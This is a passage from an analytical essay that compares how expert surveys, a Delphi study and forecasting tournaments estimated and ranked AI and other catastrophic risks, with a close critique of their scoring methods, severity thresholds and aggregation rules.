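| Cause of rapid gains | AI with a body or new data (0.47, 0.54) | Compute overhang (0.71, 0.56) |
| Region | US and Western Europe (0.20, 0.78) | Asia-Pacific (0.66, 0.54) |
| Average | 0.50, 0.63 | 0.77, 0.50 |

Multiplying average impact by average likelihood gives 0.39 for Emergence and 0.32 for Accelerating Change, so Emergence ranks as worse. But if the conditions are independent, their likelihoods should be multiplied together instead of averaged. That gives Accelerating Change a 3.9% chance and Emergence a 0.7% chance, which makes Accelerating Change about three and a half times worse. Rescaling the likelihoods would shrink both chances by the same factor, so it would not change this result.

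The change of rule causes this rank reversal, but assuming independence probably understates the risk of Emergence. A compute overhang, a fast takeoff and an early arrival could easily happen together. If each makes the others likely enough, Emergence becomes the worst future again. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, an earlier call for participants, mentions conditional probabilities as an alternative to averaging. The comparison needs these probabilities, though asking for them would have made the survey much longer.

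The comparison also depends on which impact score means no harm. Multiplying impact by likelihood assumes that score is zero, but the respondents' scale had "no effect" in the middle. If the labels were evenly spaced, a score of 0.5 meant no harm. Accelerating Change, with an average impact of exactly 0.50, would then be harmless overall, and Emergence would be worse however unlikely it was.

Even the average impacts may not be comparable across factors. Both *Scenario Mapping* and *AI Alternative Futures* told participants who were unsure about impact to pick the best or worst of the options. Such an answer compares a condition with the alternatives in the same factor, so it doesn't show whether an arms race is worse than a fast takeoff.

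### Why the worst future is in Asia

Respondents gave advanced AI from the Asia-Pacific region an impact score of 0.66, against 0.53 for Africa or Latin America and 0.20 for the United States and Western Europe. The gap of 0.46 between the Asia-Pacific region and the West is larger than the gap between AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that takes more than 40 (0.44), or between AGI and any lower level of capability (at most 0.42). Taken at face value, the scores mean that respondents cared more about where advanced AI came from than about how soon it arrived or how capable it was.

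The regions follow alliances as well as geography. The Western category includes close allies such as Japan and Australia, while the Asia-Pacific category includes Russia and the Middle East. For an American analyst, the question was close to asking whether allies or rivals getting advanced AI first would be more dangerous.

Kilian and colleagues looked for participants in universities and research groups that study AI risk, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and defence and intelligence organisations. They also recruited on forums about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They asked participants to report their own expertise, but they don't say how many came from each country. A panel recruited in Beijing might have scored the regions the other way round, and the same procedure would then have set the worst future in the West.

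Kilian and colleagues write that respondents with only basic knowledge ranked conditions "somewhat haphazardly", while more experienced ones stayed closer to the average. They suggest that experience encourages moderate judgments, though people in the same field may also have read the same arguments. With 42 responses, one person moving from one end of the impact scale to the other shifts an average by about 0.02. Fast takeoff and an arms race are that far apart, as are an arms race and power-seeking AI (0.84), so the order of the three most dangerous conditions is uncertain. The gap between Asia and the West is much larger and would remain if a few answers changed.

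### Exploring without predicting

Kilian and colleagues say they aim to outline the range of plausible futures, not to predict a specific path. They acknowledge that experts have a poor record of forecasting technology and that some participants objected to overlapping conditions. While the survey was still running, Kilian replied to a comment on *AI Alternative Futures*, calling the survey "rather ambiguous" and saying he was learning what not to do with surveys.

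The defence has some merit, because the survey covered far more factors than a two-by-two grid can and gave weight to a danger that was easy to overlook. The standard account of AI catastrophe at the time, which Kilian and colleagues associate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, centred on a fast takeoff. Respondents thought an ecosystem of interacting AI systems (0.66) more likely than AGI (0.51), and the Shadow Intelligent Networks scenario describes what could go wrong in such an ecosystem. A planner could learn from that scenario without believing any of the scores.

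But Kilian and colleagues call one future "preferable" and another "somewhat unlikely", which a purely exploratory exercise doesn't need to do. Those labels are rankings based on the averages, so the exploratory purpose is a better defence of the four scenarios than of their order.

Events since 2022 have tested a few of the conditions and ruled out Balancing Act. That scenario requires AI to stay about as capable as it was in 2022, which respondents rightly considered unlikely (0.27). By November 2026, the evaluation group METR was reporting that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

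The survey defined advanced AI as a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks humans do. Whether AI had reached that point by late 2026 is debatable. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Still, respondents had rated arrival after more than 40 years (0.43) as slightly more likely than arrival within 20 years (0.42), and that order now looks wrong. Progress has been fast but has taken years, which fits the survey's two "moderate" kinds of takeoff better than a takeoff within days.

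The strongest models in late 2026 came from American companies, so advanced AI now seems most likely to arrive before 2042 and to come from the West. None of the four futures includes that combination. Advanced AI arrives that early only in Emergence, and the high-impact conditions for that future place the AI in Asia.

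## A 2026 Delphi study that ranked 24 AI risks

Kilian and colleagues asked their experts one set of questions and averaged the answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, instead used the Delphi method, with 272 experts from 37 countries rating 24 AI risks over three rounds. The order of the main risks depends on which of the reported figures a reader uses to rank them.

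### The method and its record

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. In an experiment they published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from roughly 170 to 360 by the fifth questionnaire, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

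Helmer then tried long-range forecasting with Theodore Gordon, with whom he later invented cross-impact analysis. For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), six panels forecast developments in science, population, automation, space, war and weapons up to 50 years ahead. The panels expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and their typical forecast for controlled fusion power was the mid-1980s. None of these has happened. They expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. They were closer on computing, expecting that by around 1980 many people would be able to search central stores of data.

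The space forecasts failed largely because governments stopped paying. The last astronauts left the Moon in 1972. Engineers knew what rockets could do but had no special knowledge of what voters would fund. AI experts have a similar problem when they estimate harms that depend on what governments do by 2030.

Delphi looks better in experiments than in these forecasts. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of independent answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight. But many of the experiments used students and questions with known answers. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg concluded that Delphi panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform to the group's answer. The record supports using Delphi instead of a single round of questions, but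 provides little evidence about whether a panel can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Three rounds and 100 points

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ran its three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. They joined through direct invitations, referrals or self-nomination. Of the 826 invited people who could be tracked, 163 took part. The full panel had 272 members, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

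For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective measures. This is a clear improvement on the 2022 survey, whose likelihoods for three periods added up to 1.51, because points that must total 100 can be read as probabilities. The points also show whether an expert expects moderate harm for certain or a small chance of disaster.

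Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had its own panel. The panel for lack of transparency had 163 members, and the one for environmental harm had 34. Specialists may understand a risk better, but they may also be unusually worried about it, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers chose specialists over forecasters with proven records because they thought generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They warn that the specialists' probability estimates may be less accurate as a result.

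Between rounds, the team showed participants charts of the group's ratings and written reasons for them. Some participants changed their ratings, including one expert who raised the scores for competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to build AI) after reading comments that attributed severe harms to cutting corners on safety. Another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." In later rounds, the survey filled in each participant's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged.

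The team formally tested for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not on severity, so the severity ranking is based on averages of the experts' answers. In those answers, the experts disagreed most about how many points to assign to catastrophe.

### Two ways to find the worst risk

The paper's table of the five most severe risks sorts them by mean severity. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains the calculation. The five severity levels are numbered 1 to 5, and the mean weights each number by the share of points an expert gives that level. For example, an expert who gives 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to levels 1 through 5 has a mean of 2.55.

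The table below adds each risk's chance of catastrophe and two risks from outside the top five. The chance for AI misalignment fell by 8 points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have been about 17% without them. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information with mitigations come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. That article misstates the experts' top concern, so these two figures are less reliable than the others.

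| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| AI misalignment | below the top five | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Environmental harm | below the top five | 17% | 12% | 34 |
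| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% | 71 |

Competitive dynamics ties for first by mean severity but ranks sixth in this table by chance of catastrophe. False information ranks fifth by mean severity but last in the table by chance of catastrophe. The team uses both orders, and its interactive chart, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe by default.

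The chart's bars are described as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but they show the average number of points that experts gave that level when dividing 100 points among the severity levels. A bar at 20% could mean that every expert gave catastrophe 20 points, or that one expert in five gave it all 100 and the rest gave it none.

All five published intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. If the panels are independent, the interval widths imply a gap of roughly 2.6 standard errors between dangerous capabilities and false information, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is roughly 1.4 standard errors, so their order could easily change with a different panel. The environmental panel is so small that one member who moved all 100 points onto or off catastrophe would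 shift its average by about three points.

The ranking also depends on the policy baseline, because mitigations reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics but only about 5 for environmental harm. An official who expects no new policy and ranks risks by mean severity would leave environmental harm out of the top five, while one who expects sensible policy and ranks by the chance of catastrophe would put it level with the two highest risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

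The size of each drop may reflect more than how easily governments could reduce that risk. The team notes that work on some risks may already be under way and that a risk that starts higher has further to fall, but the study's design cannot separate these explanations. The team kept its description of mitigations short to avoid anchoring participants on numbers. One participant objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers don't cut costs on safety. Another noticed that their own answers for the two baselines differed by about five points and wondered how much of that came from a liking for round numbers.

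### Re-ranking with wider gaps between the levels

Mean severity treats the five levels as evenly spaced, although they are ordinal. In MIT FutureTech's example, the 5 points placed on catastrophe contribute about a tenth of the mean of 2.55. If each level were ten times as bad as the one below, with values of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the same answers would average 683, and catastrophe would contribute nearly three-quarters of that.

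The paper's table gives the mean and the chance of catastrophe for each of its top five risks, which limits the range of scores each could have on this wider scale. Dangerous capabilities has a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, which adds 0.215 × 10,000, or 2,150, to its score. The other 78.5% of the points must average about level 3.08 to produce a mean of 3.49. The total score is therefore between 2,283, if those points are all on levels 3 and 4, and 2,694, if they are split between levels 1 and 4.

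| Risk | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 2,283 | 2,694 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 2,242 | 2,650 |
| Power centralization | 1,981 | 2,384 |
| Competitive dynamics | 1,886 | 2,269 |
| False information | 1,533 | 1,923 |

Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities no longer tie. The highest possible score for competitive dynamics is just below the lowest possible score for dangerous capabilities, ignoring rounding in the published figures. False information certainly ranks below dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization. The order of dangerous capabilities and weapons is still uncertain, but their scores are so close that it hardly matters.

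A factor of ten is small compared with the gaps between the study's thresholds for financial loss, which are $10,000 for minor harm, $1 million for substantial harm, $100 million for severe harm and $100 billion for catastrophe. Each threshold is at least 100 times the one before. If each level of harm counts as 100 times worse than the level below, the five risks rank in exact order of their chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, environmental harm and governance failure (14%) also overtake false information, which then ranks eighth at best.

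Another drawback of even spacing here is that the lowest levels are nearly useless for worldwide harm over five years. A single death counts as substantial. One expert put no points on minor harm from competitive dynamics because a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Another calculated that 200 graphic designers who each lost a year's pay of $50,000 would together lose more than $1 million, which also counts as substantial. If most risks start at about level 3, small differences in the middle of the scale decide the ranking by mean severity, where only 0.05 separates first place from fifth.

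### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's scale covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths and financial losses to damage to privacy and democracy. The catastrophic level begins at more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a permanent authoritarian takeover, and includes human extinction. MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by whichever reached the highest level.

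Under this rule, a risk that reaches the top level in one column scores the same as one that reaches it in all ten. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of costing $100 billion and another has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and both are otherwise negligible. The financial risk ranks higher by mean severity (1.8 against 1.4) and by chance of catastrophe (20% against 10%), so a government that used either number to set priorities would put it ahead of the risk of human extinction.

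The columns also imply odd dollar values for a death. At the threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths are equated with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The severe level ranges from $1 million per death at its lower end (about 100 deaths and $100 million) to $10,000 at its upper end (a million deaths and $10 billion). The team acknowledges that its anchors may not be equivalent and suggests that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. It argues, correctly, that it needed some common scale to compare such different harms, and it proposes a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

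The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. After a pilot with six experts, they raised it to $100 billion, partly because cybercrime already cost more than $10 billion a year. The severe level still ends at $10 billion, so no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in that range.

Participants also had to decide whether to add up losses over time. Losses added up this way can count as catastrophic even though most readers of a headline about catastrophic risk would picture something worse. One expert wrote that AI scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over the five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole became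 richer. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, AI would reach the same total by adding a billion tonnes over five years, or about half a percent of global emissions.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the study, says that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Experts put 18 of the 24 risks at or above that level. But the frameworks the paper cites concern dam safety, where a failure can drown people downstream. A 10% chance of that is hard to compare with a 10% chance that losses from fraud add up to $100 billion worldwide, which weakens the team's argument for urgent regulation. The paper itself calls 10% a descriptive reference level and warns that small changes to the scale could move risks across it.

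Harm to AI systems had no column. The team told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. One participant thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but might be far worse than all factory farming if AI systems could suffer. The team left AI welfare out of its charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant. AI welfare is still included in the headline claim that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Animals had no column either, so the study probably understates harm to them too.

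### Causes and effects in one list

The 24 categories come from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from published frameworks. Some are harms, such as fraud, while others are conditions that make harms more likely, such as competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency. Experts disagreed on how to score these conditions. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it leads directly to unsafe systems and racing. Another rated lack of transparency low because other categories already covered any harm it might cause.

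Raters can score a cause of other risks with or without the harm it leads to, and either convention is reasonable if everyone uses it. If raters include that harm, competitive dynamics belongs near the top of the list, and an accident caused by a rushed release counts both there and under the accident's own category. If they leave it out, competitive dynamics has little harm to score. The rank of competitive dynamics partly reflects how many of the 68 raters took each view.

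This overlap also makes the probabilities hard to combine. The team warns that 18 risks at 10% or more do not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because it never asked about the risks together and catastrophes are probably correlated. If the ratings are taken as probabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance would be 85%.

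Some categories are also much broader than others. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools, while risks to public information are split into three categories: false information, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. The team chose this level of detail because rating finer categories would have been too much work for participants, who already had hundreds of ratings to give.

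### How much of the harm does AI add?

Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, summarised it in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). In a comment, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not only AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate AI with everything because it is becoming part of everything.

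The survey asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" each risk, and nearly all the definitions mention AI, which suggests that experts were meant to count only harm from AI. But the written comments suggest that not everyone read it that way. An expert on the loss of a shared reality counted the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic among the harms caused by people's disagreements. An expert on cyberattacks began with the damage from all such attacks before narrowing it to those that involve AI. An expert on unequal performance asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some patients, who then wait longer for transplants. How much harm the formula does depends on whether those patients would otherwise get a better test or none.

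A few such readings could have a large effect on an average. Suppose nine in ten experts give false information a 3% chance of catastrophe, and one in ten gives it 100% because they believe existing losses already qualify. The average would be 12.7%, almost exactly the published figure, although nearly everyone on the panel thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. There is no evidence that the real ratings look like this, but if they did, the median would be far below the average, so reporting both would be an easy safeguard.

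Grilo's objection matters more for some risks than for others. Fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks existed long before AI, so much of the expected harm might happen without it. An AI system that pursues its own goals has no equivalent in a world without AI. Subtracting the harm that would occur without AI would probably move misalignment up the ranking and false information further down. The study can't show how far they would move, because it didn't ask experts to compare the harm with and without AI.

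### What the experts worry about most

All 272 experts were also asked to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). Competitive dynamics and false information are among the top five risks by severity but not among these five.

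How the risks were divided into categories probably determined which one ranked first. If disinformation and the loss of a shared reality were one category, it would rank above weapons and cyberattacks unless more than three-quarters of the people who chose one had also chosen the other, which would be a lot of overlap when each person had only three choices. Merging the two would lead a government that follows the list to focus on public information instead of weapons.

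Overreliance, which covers people who trust AI too much or become emotionally dependent on it, ranked eighth among the concerns but only 20th by severity. The team suggests that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that they care about something the severity scale leaves out. The comments offer some support for the second explanation. One participant passed over risks that governments and companies would probably bring under control, and chose overreliance because it develops silently and is very hard to reverse. The severity scale mentions irreversible environmental damage and authoritarian lock-in, but it doesn't cover people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves. The list of concerns may be a better guide than the severity ranking for anyone who thinks the worst outcome is the one that is hardest to undo.

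### Panels of language models

The team used language models to help summarise the experts' written comments. One expert quoted a line from an AI-written summary, which reported the view that AI has no true goals of its own, and argued against it at length. A summary that leaves out a minority's best argument could influence the next round, so it helps that participants could also read the original comments.

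*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human panel with language models that play experts with different backgrounds, exchange reasons and revise their estimates of how AI affects cybersecurity risk. Their estimates correlated strongly with measured results on three benchmarks and improved as the models received more evidence. In one comparison, the model panel's estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other.

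This is better evidence than Ross and Ross offered for their simulated experts, whose judgments they did not compare with those of people. But it doesn't show that such a panel could rank the 24 risks. Researchers can check estimates of benchmark scores against known results, but they can't check an estimated chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 that way. Agreement with human panels is also a weak test, because models that have learned from human experts' writing may repeat the experts' mistakes, including any confusion between the total harm and the part that AI adds.

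A more promising use of a panel of models would be to test the questionnaire, since the human study took three months and would be hard to repeat with different wording. Researchers could first check whether the models reproduce the 2026 human ranking under the original wording. They could then ask the same questions with the financial threshold at $10 billion and at $1 trillion, with extinction as its own level, or with an instruction to count only the harm that AI adds. If one of these changes altered the models' ranking, researchers would know which version to put to human experts next.

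## A forecasting tournament that put probabilities on catastrophe and extinction

The Delphi researchers chose specialists over forecasters with proven records. Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited both for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" estimated the chances of global disasters up to 2100 and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people who scored near the top of earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within two years. The institute has since scored some of the tournament's short-range questions, so readers can compare participants' forecasts of catastrophe with their accuracy on those questions.

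### Stages and rewards

Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments before settling on final answers. Good written arguments could win prizes. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, explains that because nobody could check some answers for decades, the institute also asked participants to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say about dates after 2030. Those who came closest earned a higher "reciprocal" score.

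Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning they were good at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The lower figure would deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting disasters, but nobody knows whether they are over such long periods. Hadshar adds that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

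Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no one can be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

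The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. Readers commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement see preventing human extinction as a priority.

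### Where the order changes

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. The table gives median probabilities by 2100, with each threat's own specialists in the expert columns. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

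| Threat | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe implies that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. Forecasters argued that a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and that people on isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets. They disagreed about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin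 harvests.

The experts ranked AI first for both catastrophe and extinction, so the top threat depends on the group chosen for catastrophe but not for extinction. The experts' second-ranked threat is less clear. In the table, engineered pathogens rank above nuclear weapons for extinction, yet Williams writes that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, considered biological risks the least likely of the three to cause either outcome. The order differs in the table because it compares estimates from seven biorisk specialists with those from 13 nuclear specialists. The institute also asked about pathogens in a separate survey without written reasons, because it feared that a discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

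The superforecasters' probabilities can rank either AI or nuclear weapons first by expected deaths. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 0.074% chance from nuclear weapons to about 6 million. But nuclear weapons are more likely to cause a catastrophe that stops short of extinction, with a 3.9% chance against 1.75% for AI. Nuclear weapons therefore rank above AI only if such catastrophes kill more than about 1.1 billion people on average. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is 800 million deaths, so the ranking depends on how far the average death toll exceeds that threshold, which forecasters were not asked to estimate.

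The time horizon changes the order too. Each cell below gives the median for AI, then the median for nuclear weapons.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01%, 0.5% | 0.73%, 1.83% | 2.13%, 4% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35%, 1% | 5%, 3.4% | 12%, 8% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001%, 0.001% | 0.03%, 0.01% | 0.38%, 0.074% |
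| Extinction, experts | 0.02%, 0.02% | 1.1%, 0.12% | 3%, 0.55% |

AI is not the top-ranked threat in any row for 2030, but by 2050 it has overtaken nuclear weapons in every row except the first. A government planning for the next few years and a foundation planning for the century could therefore use the same expert forecasts and rank different threats first.

Participants considered more than probability when setting spending priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters, although superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely. When superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no previous spending on these risks, they gave nuclear risk the most in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw current spending on AI risk as too low.

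All these figures may also depend on how the Forecasting Research Institute asked for them. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, a parallel survey of the public produced estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. If the effect were the same size for every threat, it would not change their ranking, but it would make the percentages almost meaningless.

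### Scoring the short-range questions

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
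| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, since language models that improve at competition mathematics also tend to improve at exams, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent.

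Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

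Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat the simple assumption that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple assumptions do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat extending current trends.

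The institute also sorted participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with those views for any of the risks. One likely reason is that Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI did not stand out in their short-range forecasts, so they could earn the same accuracy score as people who were less worried.

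Some forecasts made since then have been too high rather than too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected scores near 90% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. The best scores ended up closer to 80%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, roughly once a month. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in a spring 2026 survey predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours on this measure.

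The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm at two thresholds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and 5% by 2100.

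In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 5% and 12% for the same two dates. The later figures are lower, which is surprising because AI progressed faster than expected in between. The difference is probably due to different people answering, since the tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk.

Experts also gave separate estimates for slow and fast AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the fast one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. The typical expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the fast one, more than to all other causes combined.

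The panel also worried that rapid progress could cause harms other than deaths. In the fast world, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A reader who considers dictatorship the worst outcome would find this more alarming than the 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the same world. The panel's tenth survey covered benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year rise in life expectancy as one possible result of rapid progress.

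Since September 2026, the institute has also published forecasts from AI models. The median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, both higher than the experts' figures. In July, one AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions, which is a reason to take these forecasts seriously. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers still have to find out how much this success declines on less ordinary questions. The models also disagreed, and their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

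### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

The Delphi study estimated a 21.5% chance that one category of risk, dangerous capabilities, would cause a catastrophe within five years. The expert panel's estimate for all AI catastrophes together was about 70 times lower, at 0.3% by 2030. But the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, while the panel's was about 800 million.

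The tournament asked about pathogens at two thresholds, which gives a rough idea of how much the threshold matters. When it dropped from a tenth of humanity to a hundredth, the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens rose from 0.8% to 4%, and the biorisk experts' rose from 3% to 10.25%. A tenfold lower threshold therefore raised the medians by a factor of 3.4 to 5. A million deaths is almost three tenfold steps below 800 million. If AI followed the same pattern down to a million deaths, the panel's 0.3% would become somewhere between 11% and 32%.

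This extrapolation uses one kind of threat to estimate another, so it shows only that the threshold could explain most of the gap. Other differences also contribute. The Delphi scale counted $100 billion in losses as catastrophic even if nobody died. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is closer to that standard. Its experts gave such an event a 62% chance overall and placed a quarter of that chance before 2031, or about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). That is similar to many of the Delphi figures, although the panel's death threshold was far lower.

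The Delphi study also reported averages, while the tournament and the panel reported medians. A few very high estimates can raise an average a lot but barely change a median.

The difference in thresholds doesn't make either study wrong. A finance ministry might reasonably care about the Delphi threshold, while someone worried about the survival of civilisation would want the tournament's. But it would be a mistake to compare a Delphi figure for fraud with a tournament figure for nuclear war and conclude that fraud is the greater danger.

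### Weighting experts by their record

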